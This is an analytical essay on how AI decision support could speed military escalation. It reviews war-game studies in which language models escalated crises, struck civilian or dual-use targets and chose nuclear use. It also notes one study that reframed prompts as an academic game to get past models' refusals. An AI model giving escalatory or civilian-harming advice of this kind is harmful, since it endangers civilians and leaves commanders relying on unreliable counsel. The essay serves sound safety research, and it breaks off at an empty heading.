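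In other ways the analogy exaggerates the speed of a war. Trading programs bought and sold without a person's approval, which a decision-support system needs. A sale takes effect in a fraction of a second, but a missile takes minutes to arrive and a ship may take days.

Military escalation would be harder to reverse or stop than the crash was. Prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of the strangest trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Exchanges have since installed circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone when prices move too fast, while two enemies have no common authority that could stop them both. The crash is good evidence that interacting systems can surprise their owners, but much weaker evidence that a war could start in seconds.

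### The loss of pauses

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to AI Frontiers, US leaders considered many of their most dangerous options in the first days and then dropped them. People under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and talking them out of a bad one can take hours. If the crisis had lasted only an hour, US leaders might have acted on one of those early options.

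A much shorter pause mattered on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alert. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, think Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. That is hard to know, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

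Petrov needed only enough time to ask whether the warning made sense. Programmers could now write a rule to flag a warning of five missiles as likely false. But the next false alarm may be strange in a way nobody has thought of, and somebody will again need a few minutes to notice.

Pauses also let enemies communicate. Suppose one side destroys a missile battery at midnight, then offers a ceasefire through a neutral government. The offer takes four hours to reach the enemy's leaders and be seriously discussed. If the attacker is carrying out 50 strikes a day, about eight more land in that time. At 1,000 a day, roughly the rate on the first day of the war with Iran, about 167 do, and the enemy could reasonably conclude that the offer was a trick. The attacker's leaders could order a halt while they wait for a reply, but they would have to think of it in time and overrule staff who have a new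 list of targets ready.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn, who divided the path from a disagreement to all-out nuclear war into 44 steps. Each step is partly a warning of what will follow if the enemy doesn't back down. For the warning to work, the enemy has to notice it and have time to respond before the next step. If a force climbs ten steps in an hour, the other side will probably see one large attack, even if each step was meant as a separate warning.

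Ford also points out that deterrence requires some risk of escalation, because an enemy who sees no danger has no reason to hold back. Leaders therefore have to judge how much risk is enough, and they need to see how the other side reacts before they add more.

### Strikes on shared radars and command posts

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or weapons, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Klare explains that the major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for both forces for economy and convenience. Some of their missiles, including China's DF-17, can also carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a defender may not know which kind is coming until the missile lands.

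Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, considers this a greater danger than AI inside nuclear command. Leaders of two nuclear powers at war try to win the conventional battle while keeping the enemy from using nuclear weapons. Destroying a command post might greatly help them win the battle but also make the enemy much more likely to use nuclear weapons. Ford thinks AI could become very good at winning battles, which is largely a matter of calculation. He doubts that anyone can automate the task of preventing nuclear use, because it depends on the fears and politics of particular people.

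The pace of strikes matters as well as the choice of targets. Suppose planning software ranks 2,000 targets by how much their loss would weaken the enemy's air defences. Twenty of them also serve nuclear forces, but the database doesn't say so. If the attacker hits 50 targets a day without regard to this second role, it will hit one of the 20 about every other day, which gives the enemy's leaders time to work out what is happening and send a warning. At 1,000 strikes a day, the attacker hits about ten of them on the first day. Losing ten nuclear-related sites in 24 hours looks much more like an attempt to disarm the country, and its leaders may feel they must use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

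The danger also comes from Chinese attacks. AI Frontiers describes how China's "intelligentization" programme, which aims to build AI into military operations, uses it to help plan rapid attacks on the enemy's kill chain, the links between detecting a target and striking it. The more JADC2 shares with NC3, the more likely it is that a Chinese attack meant to blind US conventional forces will also damage nuclear command. Hyten's and Richard's remarks therefore matter even if no false track ever passes from one system to the other.

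The closest real case is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz report an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system used in the fighting was 94 percent accurate. They infer that one strike in 17 may have been wrong, and warn that a single mistaken strike on a nuclear-capable missile could have irreversible consequences. The inference is loose, because a system's accuracy at identifying targets doesn't tell us what share of strikes go wrong, and officers may have rejected some of its suggestions.

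Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, states that India did attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons in that war, but does not name a site. If this is correct, the case supports both sides of the argument, because a nuclear power carried out the kind of strike that worries Klare and Ford, yet Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### A simple model of speed

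Simple arithmetic helps isolate the effect of speed. Suppose two sides exchange blows, each reply is g times as violent as the blow before it, and national leaders can step in after an hour. In that hour there is time for two replies if they come every 30 minutes, and 20 if they come every three minutes. The nth reply is gⁿ times as violent as the first blow, which counts as 1 in the table.

| | Replies every 30 minutes | Replies every 3 minutes |
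|---|---|---|
| Replies in the hour | 2 | 20 |
| Last reply, g = 1.2 | 1.4 | 38 |
| All replies added up, g = 1.2 | 2.6 | 224 |
| Last reply, g = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| All replies added up, g = 0.9 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

Faster replies amplify both escalation and de-escalation. If each strike is 20 percent harder than the one it answers, violence grows 1.4-fold in the slow exchange and 38-fold in the fast one. If each strike is 10 percent softer, the fighting fades in both exchanges, but more in the fast one. Even then, the fast exchange does more damage within the hour, because 18 more strikes land before the leaders can stop it.

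Escalation depends on how many replies the two sides exchange before leaders step in, so leaders can offset faster staff work by intervening sooner. If leaders could intervene after 15 minutes, only five of the fast replies would fit. With g at 1.2, the last reply would be 2.5 times as large as the first blow, instead of 38 times.

The model leaves out a great deal, including flight times. Suppose a side needs 10 minutes to choose its reply and its missiles need 20 to arrive. Software that cuts the choice to one minute shortens the cycle from 30 minutes to 21, which still allows fewer than three replies an hour. Violence would grow about 1.7-fold in the hour instead of 1.4-fold. Twenty replies an hour are realistic only when the action takes almost no time, as with cyberattacks, jamming, alerts or drones already overhead. The model also leaves out limits on weapon stocks. If the first blow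 were ten missiles, the twentieth reply would need 383, and the whole exchange about 2,250.

The two sides may also respond differently. If one answers each blow with 1.5 times the violence and the other with 0.6 times, violence falls by a tenth with every pair of replies, so restraint on one side can sometimes be enough to stop escalation. The value of g may also change during the fighting. Horowitz notes that people in a hurry rely more on snap judgment, which might raise g, while better information might lower it. The model also measures violence on a single scale, although one hit on a nuclear warning radar may alarm a government more than a hundred hits on supply depots. It also assumes that leaders will calm things down when they step in.

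### Reasons for doubt

No recorded war has begun in any of these ways, but that is only mildly reassuring, because nuclear powers have hardly ever fought each other with these tools. The main example is the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, which lasted only days. Horowitz thinks the evidence is too thin to settle whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely, and sets out both cases.

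AI Frontiers gives the fullest case against the fear that a machine will decide to launch nuclear weapons. It argues that political leaders trust their own judgment and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. A US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Armed forces also need AI less for nuclear war than for conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance.

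Ford mostly agrees but mentions an exception, the Soviet system Perimeter. It was apparently designed to launch the Soviet Union's remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the general staff was lost. As far as Ford knows, Russia still has it. He also sees some logic in letting AI direct nuclear weapons once all-out nuclear war has begun, when the remaining aim is to destroy enemy missiles before they launch. That would break the Biden–Xi understanding, but few people would be concerned about that by then.

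These arguments are persuasive about who gives the order, but they don't answer Klare, because a president can keep full authority and still act on a false report. AI Frontiers accepts much of this and predicts that AI will make war more likely by intensifying the arms race, encouraging miscalculation and shortening the time for decisions. It compares today's belief that AI favours whoever strikes first to the confidence in quick offensives before the First World War. Those offensives led to four years of trench warfare, but confidence in them had already helped to start the war.

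From what outsiders know, China seems to make a similar distinction between conventional and nuclear uses. According to a 2021 Pentagon report that Klare cites, Chinese strategists expect new technology to speed up war and consider AI necessary for processing information faster and better. AI Frontiers reports that China's leaders want AI to help them steer operations from Beijing, and that a study of more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related procurement requests found none for nuclear decisions. This may mean that China isn't seeking AI for that purpose, but a government would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

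Klare also cites research by the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, who found that China began automating command of its nuclear missile force in the late 1990s. By the early 2000s, the force's automated system could reportedly send orders, combine intelligence and monitor launches. Central control could prevent a local commander from starting a war by mistake. But it also gives an enemy a strong reason to attack the links to Beijing, which would leave Chinese leaders without information when they most needed it.

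Better information could calm a crisis. If a missile will arrive in ten minutes and the staff need six to assess the warning, the president has four minutes to decide. Software that finishes the assessment in two minutes would leave the president eight. Horowitz argues that the extra time could allow more careful thought and make leaders less likely to act on a false warning. Shanahan doubts that staffs would spend saved time on checking, but his doubt applies less here because presidents aren't judged by how quickly they order launches.

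Ford adds that advice should be compared with what leaders have now. As he understands it, a US president with minutes to respond to a nuclear attack has a limited menu of prepared strikes and little chance to change them. Software might let the president spare certain targets and see at once how many civilians each version would kill. Kimball fears that machine-made menus will instead leave out creative solutions a person might find. Who is right depends a good deal on which options designers include. More well-tailored strikes would be little improvement if the menu didn't also include waiting or telephoning the other leader.

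Leaders can also trust good software too little. According to Horowitz, armed forces tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and then, after some accidents, too little. After such accidents, a leader might ignore the software's correct finding that an alarm was false.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. Governments respond to what an attack hits, how much it destroys and how many people it kills. This seems right, since a country that loses a warning radar will hardly care whether software or an officer chose the target. But AI advice can change how many such targets a force hits in a day. The study also warns that speed and opacity leave more room for misperception.

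The danger probably varies between countries mainly with how safe each thinks its nuclear forces are. Leaders who are sure that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is real. Horowitz expects such countries to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems, and thinks that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. Very fast conventional attacks could push a vulnerable country further, towards launching on warning or letting local commanders fire without new orders. Horowitz counters that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, so a quicker defeat need not change their behaviour. He concedes that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack that defeats the conventional forces may also cut leaders off from their nuclear weapons.

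## Do language models recommend escalation?

Language models already do staff work that shapes what a commander sees, as Claude did inside Maven during the war with Iran. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a US project, Thunderforge, that would go further by having language models draft operations plans for the Pacific and European commands and test them in automated war games. If a model tends to recommend force, a commander with two minutes to decide may not notice, especially if the draft leaves out milder options. The DASH experiments scored plans on whether they would work, so the results don't show whether models have this tendency.

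### Eight nations played by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the war game that several later experiments build on. In each game, one language model played all eight fictional nations, and a second model described the consequences of their moves. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and each model played each version ten times.

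The five models, all now old, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. They then added up each nation's scores for each day.

All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. They also kept building up their armed forces. In the version with no initial incident, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in that version, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any version. GPT-4-Base launched nuclear attacks in about 7 percent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use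 it."

The escalation score is a poor guide to violence, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In games with no initial incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without committing any violent acts. Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4, although its nations committed about six violent acts per game and launched a nuclear attack in some games. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took about three times as many actions in total.

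*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Rivera and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that models learn this behaviour from the literature on international relations, which covers how nations escalate more than how they stop. They also gave some nations conflicting goals, so even the version with no initial incident wasn't entirely peaceful. No people played the game for comparison.

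### How experts played a similar crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison of language models with human experts in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams of advisers to the US president. In their game, a US carrier group with a new AI weapon faces many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommend when the group may fire and how it may use the weapon. The weapon then misfires, causing casualties among the militia, and the teams plan what to do next. In the main comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games by writing out a team's discussion and choosing its actions.

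GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, which makes an accidental war less likely. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, and that weapon misfires soon afterwards in the scenario.

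Of the expert teams that chose to de-escalate in the first move, 65 percent still acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 is within the margin of error.

When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese boats, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. This may be because avoiding escalation ranked below protecting American lives and the ships.

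The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. If a planning tool attached a machine-written debate to its recommendation, a commander might wrongly think that somebody had seriously argued against the plan.

The experiment asked the models to imitate a human team, though, and a model might answer differently if asked for its best advice.

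### Changing the instructions and the targets

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple changes can make the models much less escalatory. They replayed the version of Rivera and colleagues' game with no initial incident, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Some changes added a few dozen words to the instructions, and others lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They ran each setup ten times.

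| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

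The lowest temperature and the request to consider de-escalation each cut violent acts by more than 80 percent. With the request, nuclear attacks fell from roughly six across the ten runs to none. Scores still rose during the game, but by the last day they were about 40 percent lower than without the changes.

These are large effects for such small changes, but a lower score doesn't mean better advice. A nation that surrendered on the first day would score very well, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the nations achieved their other goals. A low temperature also makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is sensible. It doesn't make different models agree, and Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark of seven models, all at temperature zero, in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

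Drinkall adapted the same game to study which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 played all six fictional nations in an air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played 30 games of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

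Llama 3.1 attacked a civilian target in about two thirds of its games, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian targets, so any such choice is alarming, and a real staff would not have listed a refugee camp as an option. But the models mostly avoided these targets. Each game gave the nations up to 252 choices (six nations, 14 turns and three actions a turn), and choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 per game, or about 1.4 percent of those choices, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9, or less than 0.4 percent.

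The other results may matter more to a planner. In each game, each of the three models attacked about 15 to 17 targets that served both soldiers and civilians. Such a strike can be lawful, but only after someone has weighed its military value against the likely harm to civilians. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and shared targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall estimated each target's death toll from only three past attacks, so the rise is better evidence than the exact figures.

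This differs from the failure at Minab, where the database listed a school as a military site. Drinkall's models had accurate information about what they were attacking. A model that never chose a civilian target in this game could still recommend striking a school that was mislabeled as a military site.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran the best-known of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

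The actions formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, defined as attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the steps but not their numerical values. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would move the action one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that the increase was accidental.

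Payne counted the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Claude never reached strategic nuclear war. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only 25 percent of the time.

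No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even symbolic ones. The mildest action any model chose was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

The 95 percent figure needs some correction because Payne counts every step from the first tactical strike upwards as nuclear use, and two of the higher steps are only threats. Payne reports three cases in which a side threatened a strategic attack but the game had not crossed into nuclear use. If these cases came from three separate games that Payne counted as nuclear use, then actual use occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent. Some of those strikes may also have begun as threats that an accident escalated.

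The game's rules matter more than the counting, because they rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. Nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Threats of strategic attack earned less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one first.

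The briefings also gave the models reasons to escalate. According to one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. Another, about an expected enemy first strike, included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that conceded nothing may simply have been following its briefing. Nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons in a game with the same rules.

The set-up can't explain everything, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to threats against cities.

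GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons much more often when a game had a deadline. It reached the level Payne counts as nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne didn't test the deadline separately from the story, and two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the nation or its government with destruction. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in the scenario about mineral deposits, where the side holding more territory on the last turn took everything. The result is good evidence that the prospect of a final defeat can change a model's advice. It is especially relevant to fast battles, but the deadline was a number of turns, so GPT-5.2 didn't have to respond any faster.

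Panda and Reddie note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that headlines about such experiments called the models "bloodthirsty". A model can influence a decision by drafting the options, so the research matters even if AI Frontiers is right that no government will let AI make nuclear decisions.

Another war game had a calmer result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They expected escalation after reading Payne's work and that of Rivera and colleagues. In their first version, the players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns.

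### Newer models and single decisions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with single questions instead of a long game. They started with 151 situations written by experts and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and sometimes adding alarming sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

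Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. There was no human comparison, so it isn't clear whether experts would have recommended threats less often.

The answers also changed from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing it, and two headquarters asking the same question may get opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and recommended no escalation more often than any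 other model, but also recommended nuclear use most often.

Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2, but made no significant difference for most models.

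The fixed answer choices may have kept models from giving more moderate advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options and repeated some prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which a nuclear attack always wins. The model advises Alpha, the only nation with nuclear weapons, in the last of ten rounds. Touchent tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect to win and that the enemy can't retaliate, but doesn't mention civilians. Touchent presented this as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Nine models each played each version 30 times.

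In one version, Alpha was already certain to win without an attack. In English, GPT-5.2 and three other models still launched an attack in every run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When Touchent told Sonnet to write its reasoning in English, which it presumably did anyway, its launch rate rose to 93 percent. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched an attack in 37 percent of runs.

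This game can't show how often a model would recommend nuclear war to a real government, because Touchent removed nearly every reason against it. It does show that an instruction with no military content can more than double the rate of attack. Elbaum and Panter's good results depend on the same sensitivity to wording, so a careless sentence in a staff's instructions might undo them.

These experiments all included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

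| Experiment | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, already winning, in English | 30 of 30 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | under 2% of answers |

The two rows for Payne use his broad count, which includes some threats. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. That is far below 95 percent, so Payne's rules, briefings and long rivalries probably explain much of the remaining difference. A single figure for how often GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons would mean very little.

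### From war games to battle management

These results have almost no bearing on software that assigns interceptors. Such software receives no information about allies who might defect, and testing how a language model plays a head of state would not show whether the software was likely to recommend firing at the wrong aircraft. The results would be more relevant if a vendor used a language model to describe the tracks to the crew, because the crew might get a different description of the same aircraft each time it asked.

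These results matter much more for a tool that drafts a commander's options, because it too reads a description of a crisis and proposes a response. But a regional commander would ask about moving ships or striking a coastal radar, and would rarely have a nuclear option. The carrier game is the closest match, and in it the models were more willing than experts to hold fire. The evidence therefore doesn't show that language models generally give more warlike advice than officers would. It better supports the concern that their advice will change with the wording of the prompt, the options listed and the model used, all of which a contractor may have chosen months earlier.

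A good test of such a tool would examine the whole list of options as well as the first recommendation. Staffs are supposed to include forceful plans, so a strike on the list isn't a fault in itself. But it's worth checking whether the list also includes waiting or negotiating, because Payne found that no model ever conceded anything. The tool maker's version of the model also needs testing, since extra training, secret documents and standing instructions could make it more or less aggressive than the public model.

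None of these experiments measured what happens when a commander receives the advice. A commander can check a recommended interceptor against its range in seconds, and the West Point cadets could check advice about aircraft against a picture and a guide. But a plan to deter an enemy depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, which a commander has no comparably quick way to check. The models in Payne's games were unreliable forecasters, and their predictions were close to the opponent's actual move only 51 to 66 percent of the time. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, on the same turn that GPT-5.2's move ended in strategic nuclear war.

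## Which safeguards would still work at this speed?

Every safeguard takes time, and in a saturated battle it matters a great deal whether that time is spent before or during the attack. A rule written in peacetime adds no delay during an attack, but someone has to have foreseen the attack. A check during the attack can respond to what is happening, but it may come too late, and if it depends on a call to another headquarters, it won't work when the link is down.

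### What Directive 3000.09 covers

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main US rule on machines and the use of force. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must test both under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask the operator if it can't. Its displays must show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

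The directive applies only to weapons, including the software that a semi-autonomous weapon uses to identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. It therefore covers the label that Patriot puts on a track, but not Maven, which does similar work as separate software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think such programs have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that advice leaves human judgement intact.

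Under one proposal, the directive would require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, readable records of the system's reasoning, and a legal review of the software. Naming a person and keeping records take almost no time in battle, but they mostly help investigators afterwards. Human review is feasible for planned strikes. If 1,000 targets a day each got one minute at each of five stages, the work would take about 83 hours, or seven people on 12-hour shifts. A ship's crew with 55 seconds to decide about a missile couldn't complete such a review, so planners and air defenders need different rules.

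CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could slow software fixes. The directive requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially, and a similar rule for Maven might have delayed the functions Palantir added after the Minab strike.

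Even for weapons, the directive is most lenient in saturated battles. It waives the senior review for autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. This exemption is reasonable because nothing else may be fast enough. But crewed aircraft count as equipment, including the two-seat Tornado, so the exemption covers weapons that could repeat the Patriot mistakes of 2003.

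Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 revision widened this exemption. Previously, the weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. Now it can be elsewhere on a network, and if the network fails, the supervisor may be unable to stop it. The revision also softened a requirement that testing "ensure" proper functioning to one that it provide "sufficient confidence". But it added the limit on area to the existing limit on time.

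The Department of Defense's 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets when communications fail. The 2023 text drops that sentence. The change may matter little, since a weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous anyway, but the old wording gave engineers an explicit rule for a lost link.

Little public evidence shows how the directive works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that by March 2019, more than six years after the first version, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review. In August 2023 an official said the process had started but gave no details. The Pentagon had still disclosed little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

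### What changed in 2026

The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. The memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct and for standard testing methods, but it also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

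A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire, including cases that start with a recommendation from a decision-support system. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily introduced systems into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would close its bases to US forces.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from June, would write into law a policy on autonomous weapons and military AI, with processes for planning and oversight. A Senate panel has approved other rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But Congress had not settled the annual defence bill by October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

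The Pentagon has been moving towards greater speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The new doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It says that such systems require unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

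ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment, and set a 10-day target for legal reviews of such weapons. This is a reasonable response to Port Shuaiba, where soldiers reportedly asked for protection that never came. But his memo also allows interim approvals before the paperwork is complete, and the Gettysburg shootdown shows what can happen when a ship deploys with known faults.

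### Nuclear pledges and international texts

Governments have found it easier to agree on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The 2024 Biden–Xi understanding covers only the decision. The 2022 wording is better suited to the danger from battle management because it also covers the information used to make the decision, which a false report would distort.

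Kimball considers such pledges necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account. He proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment, with independent audits and regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. He also wants talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

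Kimball doesn't explain how a firebreak would work. One version might require a separate sensor to confirm any track from a conventional network before it could raise the nuclear alert level. This would still work if the link between the networks failed, because an unconfirmed track would not raise the alert level. But it would also delay true warnings. If confirmation took two minutes, a president with four minutes to decide would be left with two.

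International texts on military AI cover more uses but are less demanding. The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy explicitly includes decision support. Its measures for governments include testing their systems, training their users and being able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Neither the declaration nor the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, passed in December 2024, is binding.

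Governments have spent longer discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) noted that these talks had produced no binding ban and that about two dozen countries wanted to negotiate one elsewhere. Even a complete ban on such weapons would not cover AI systems that advise commanders.

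Non-binding principles can still have some effect. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that officials who want safer systems can cite such principles in internal disputes, but that the principles lose their value when a government plainly acts against them. They would help a crew under attack only if they had led to better testing and training beforehand.

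### Safeguards inside the force

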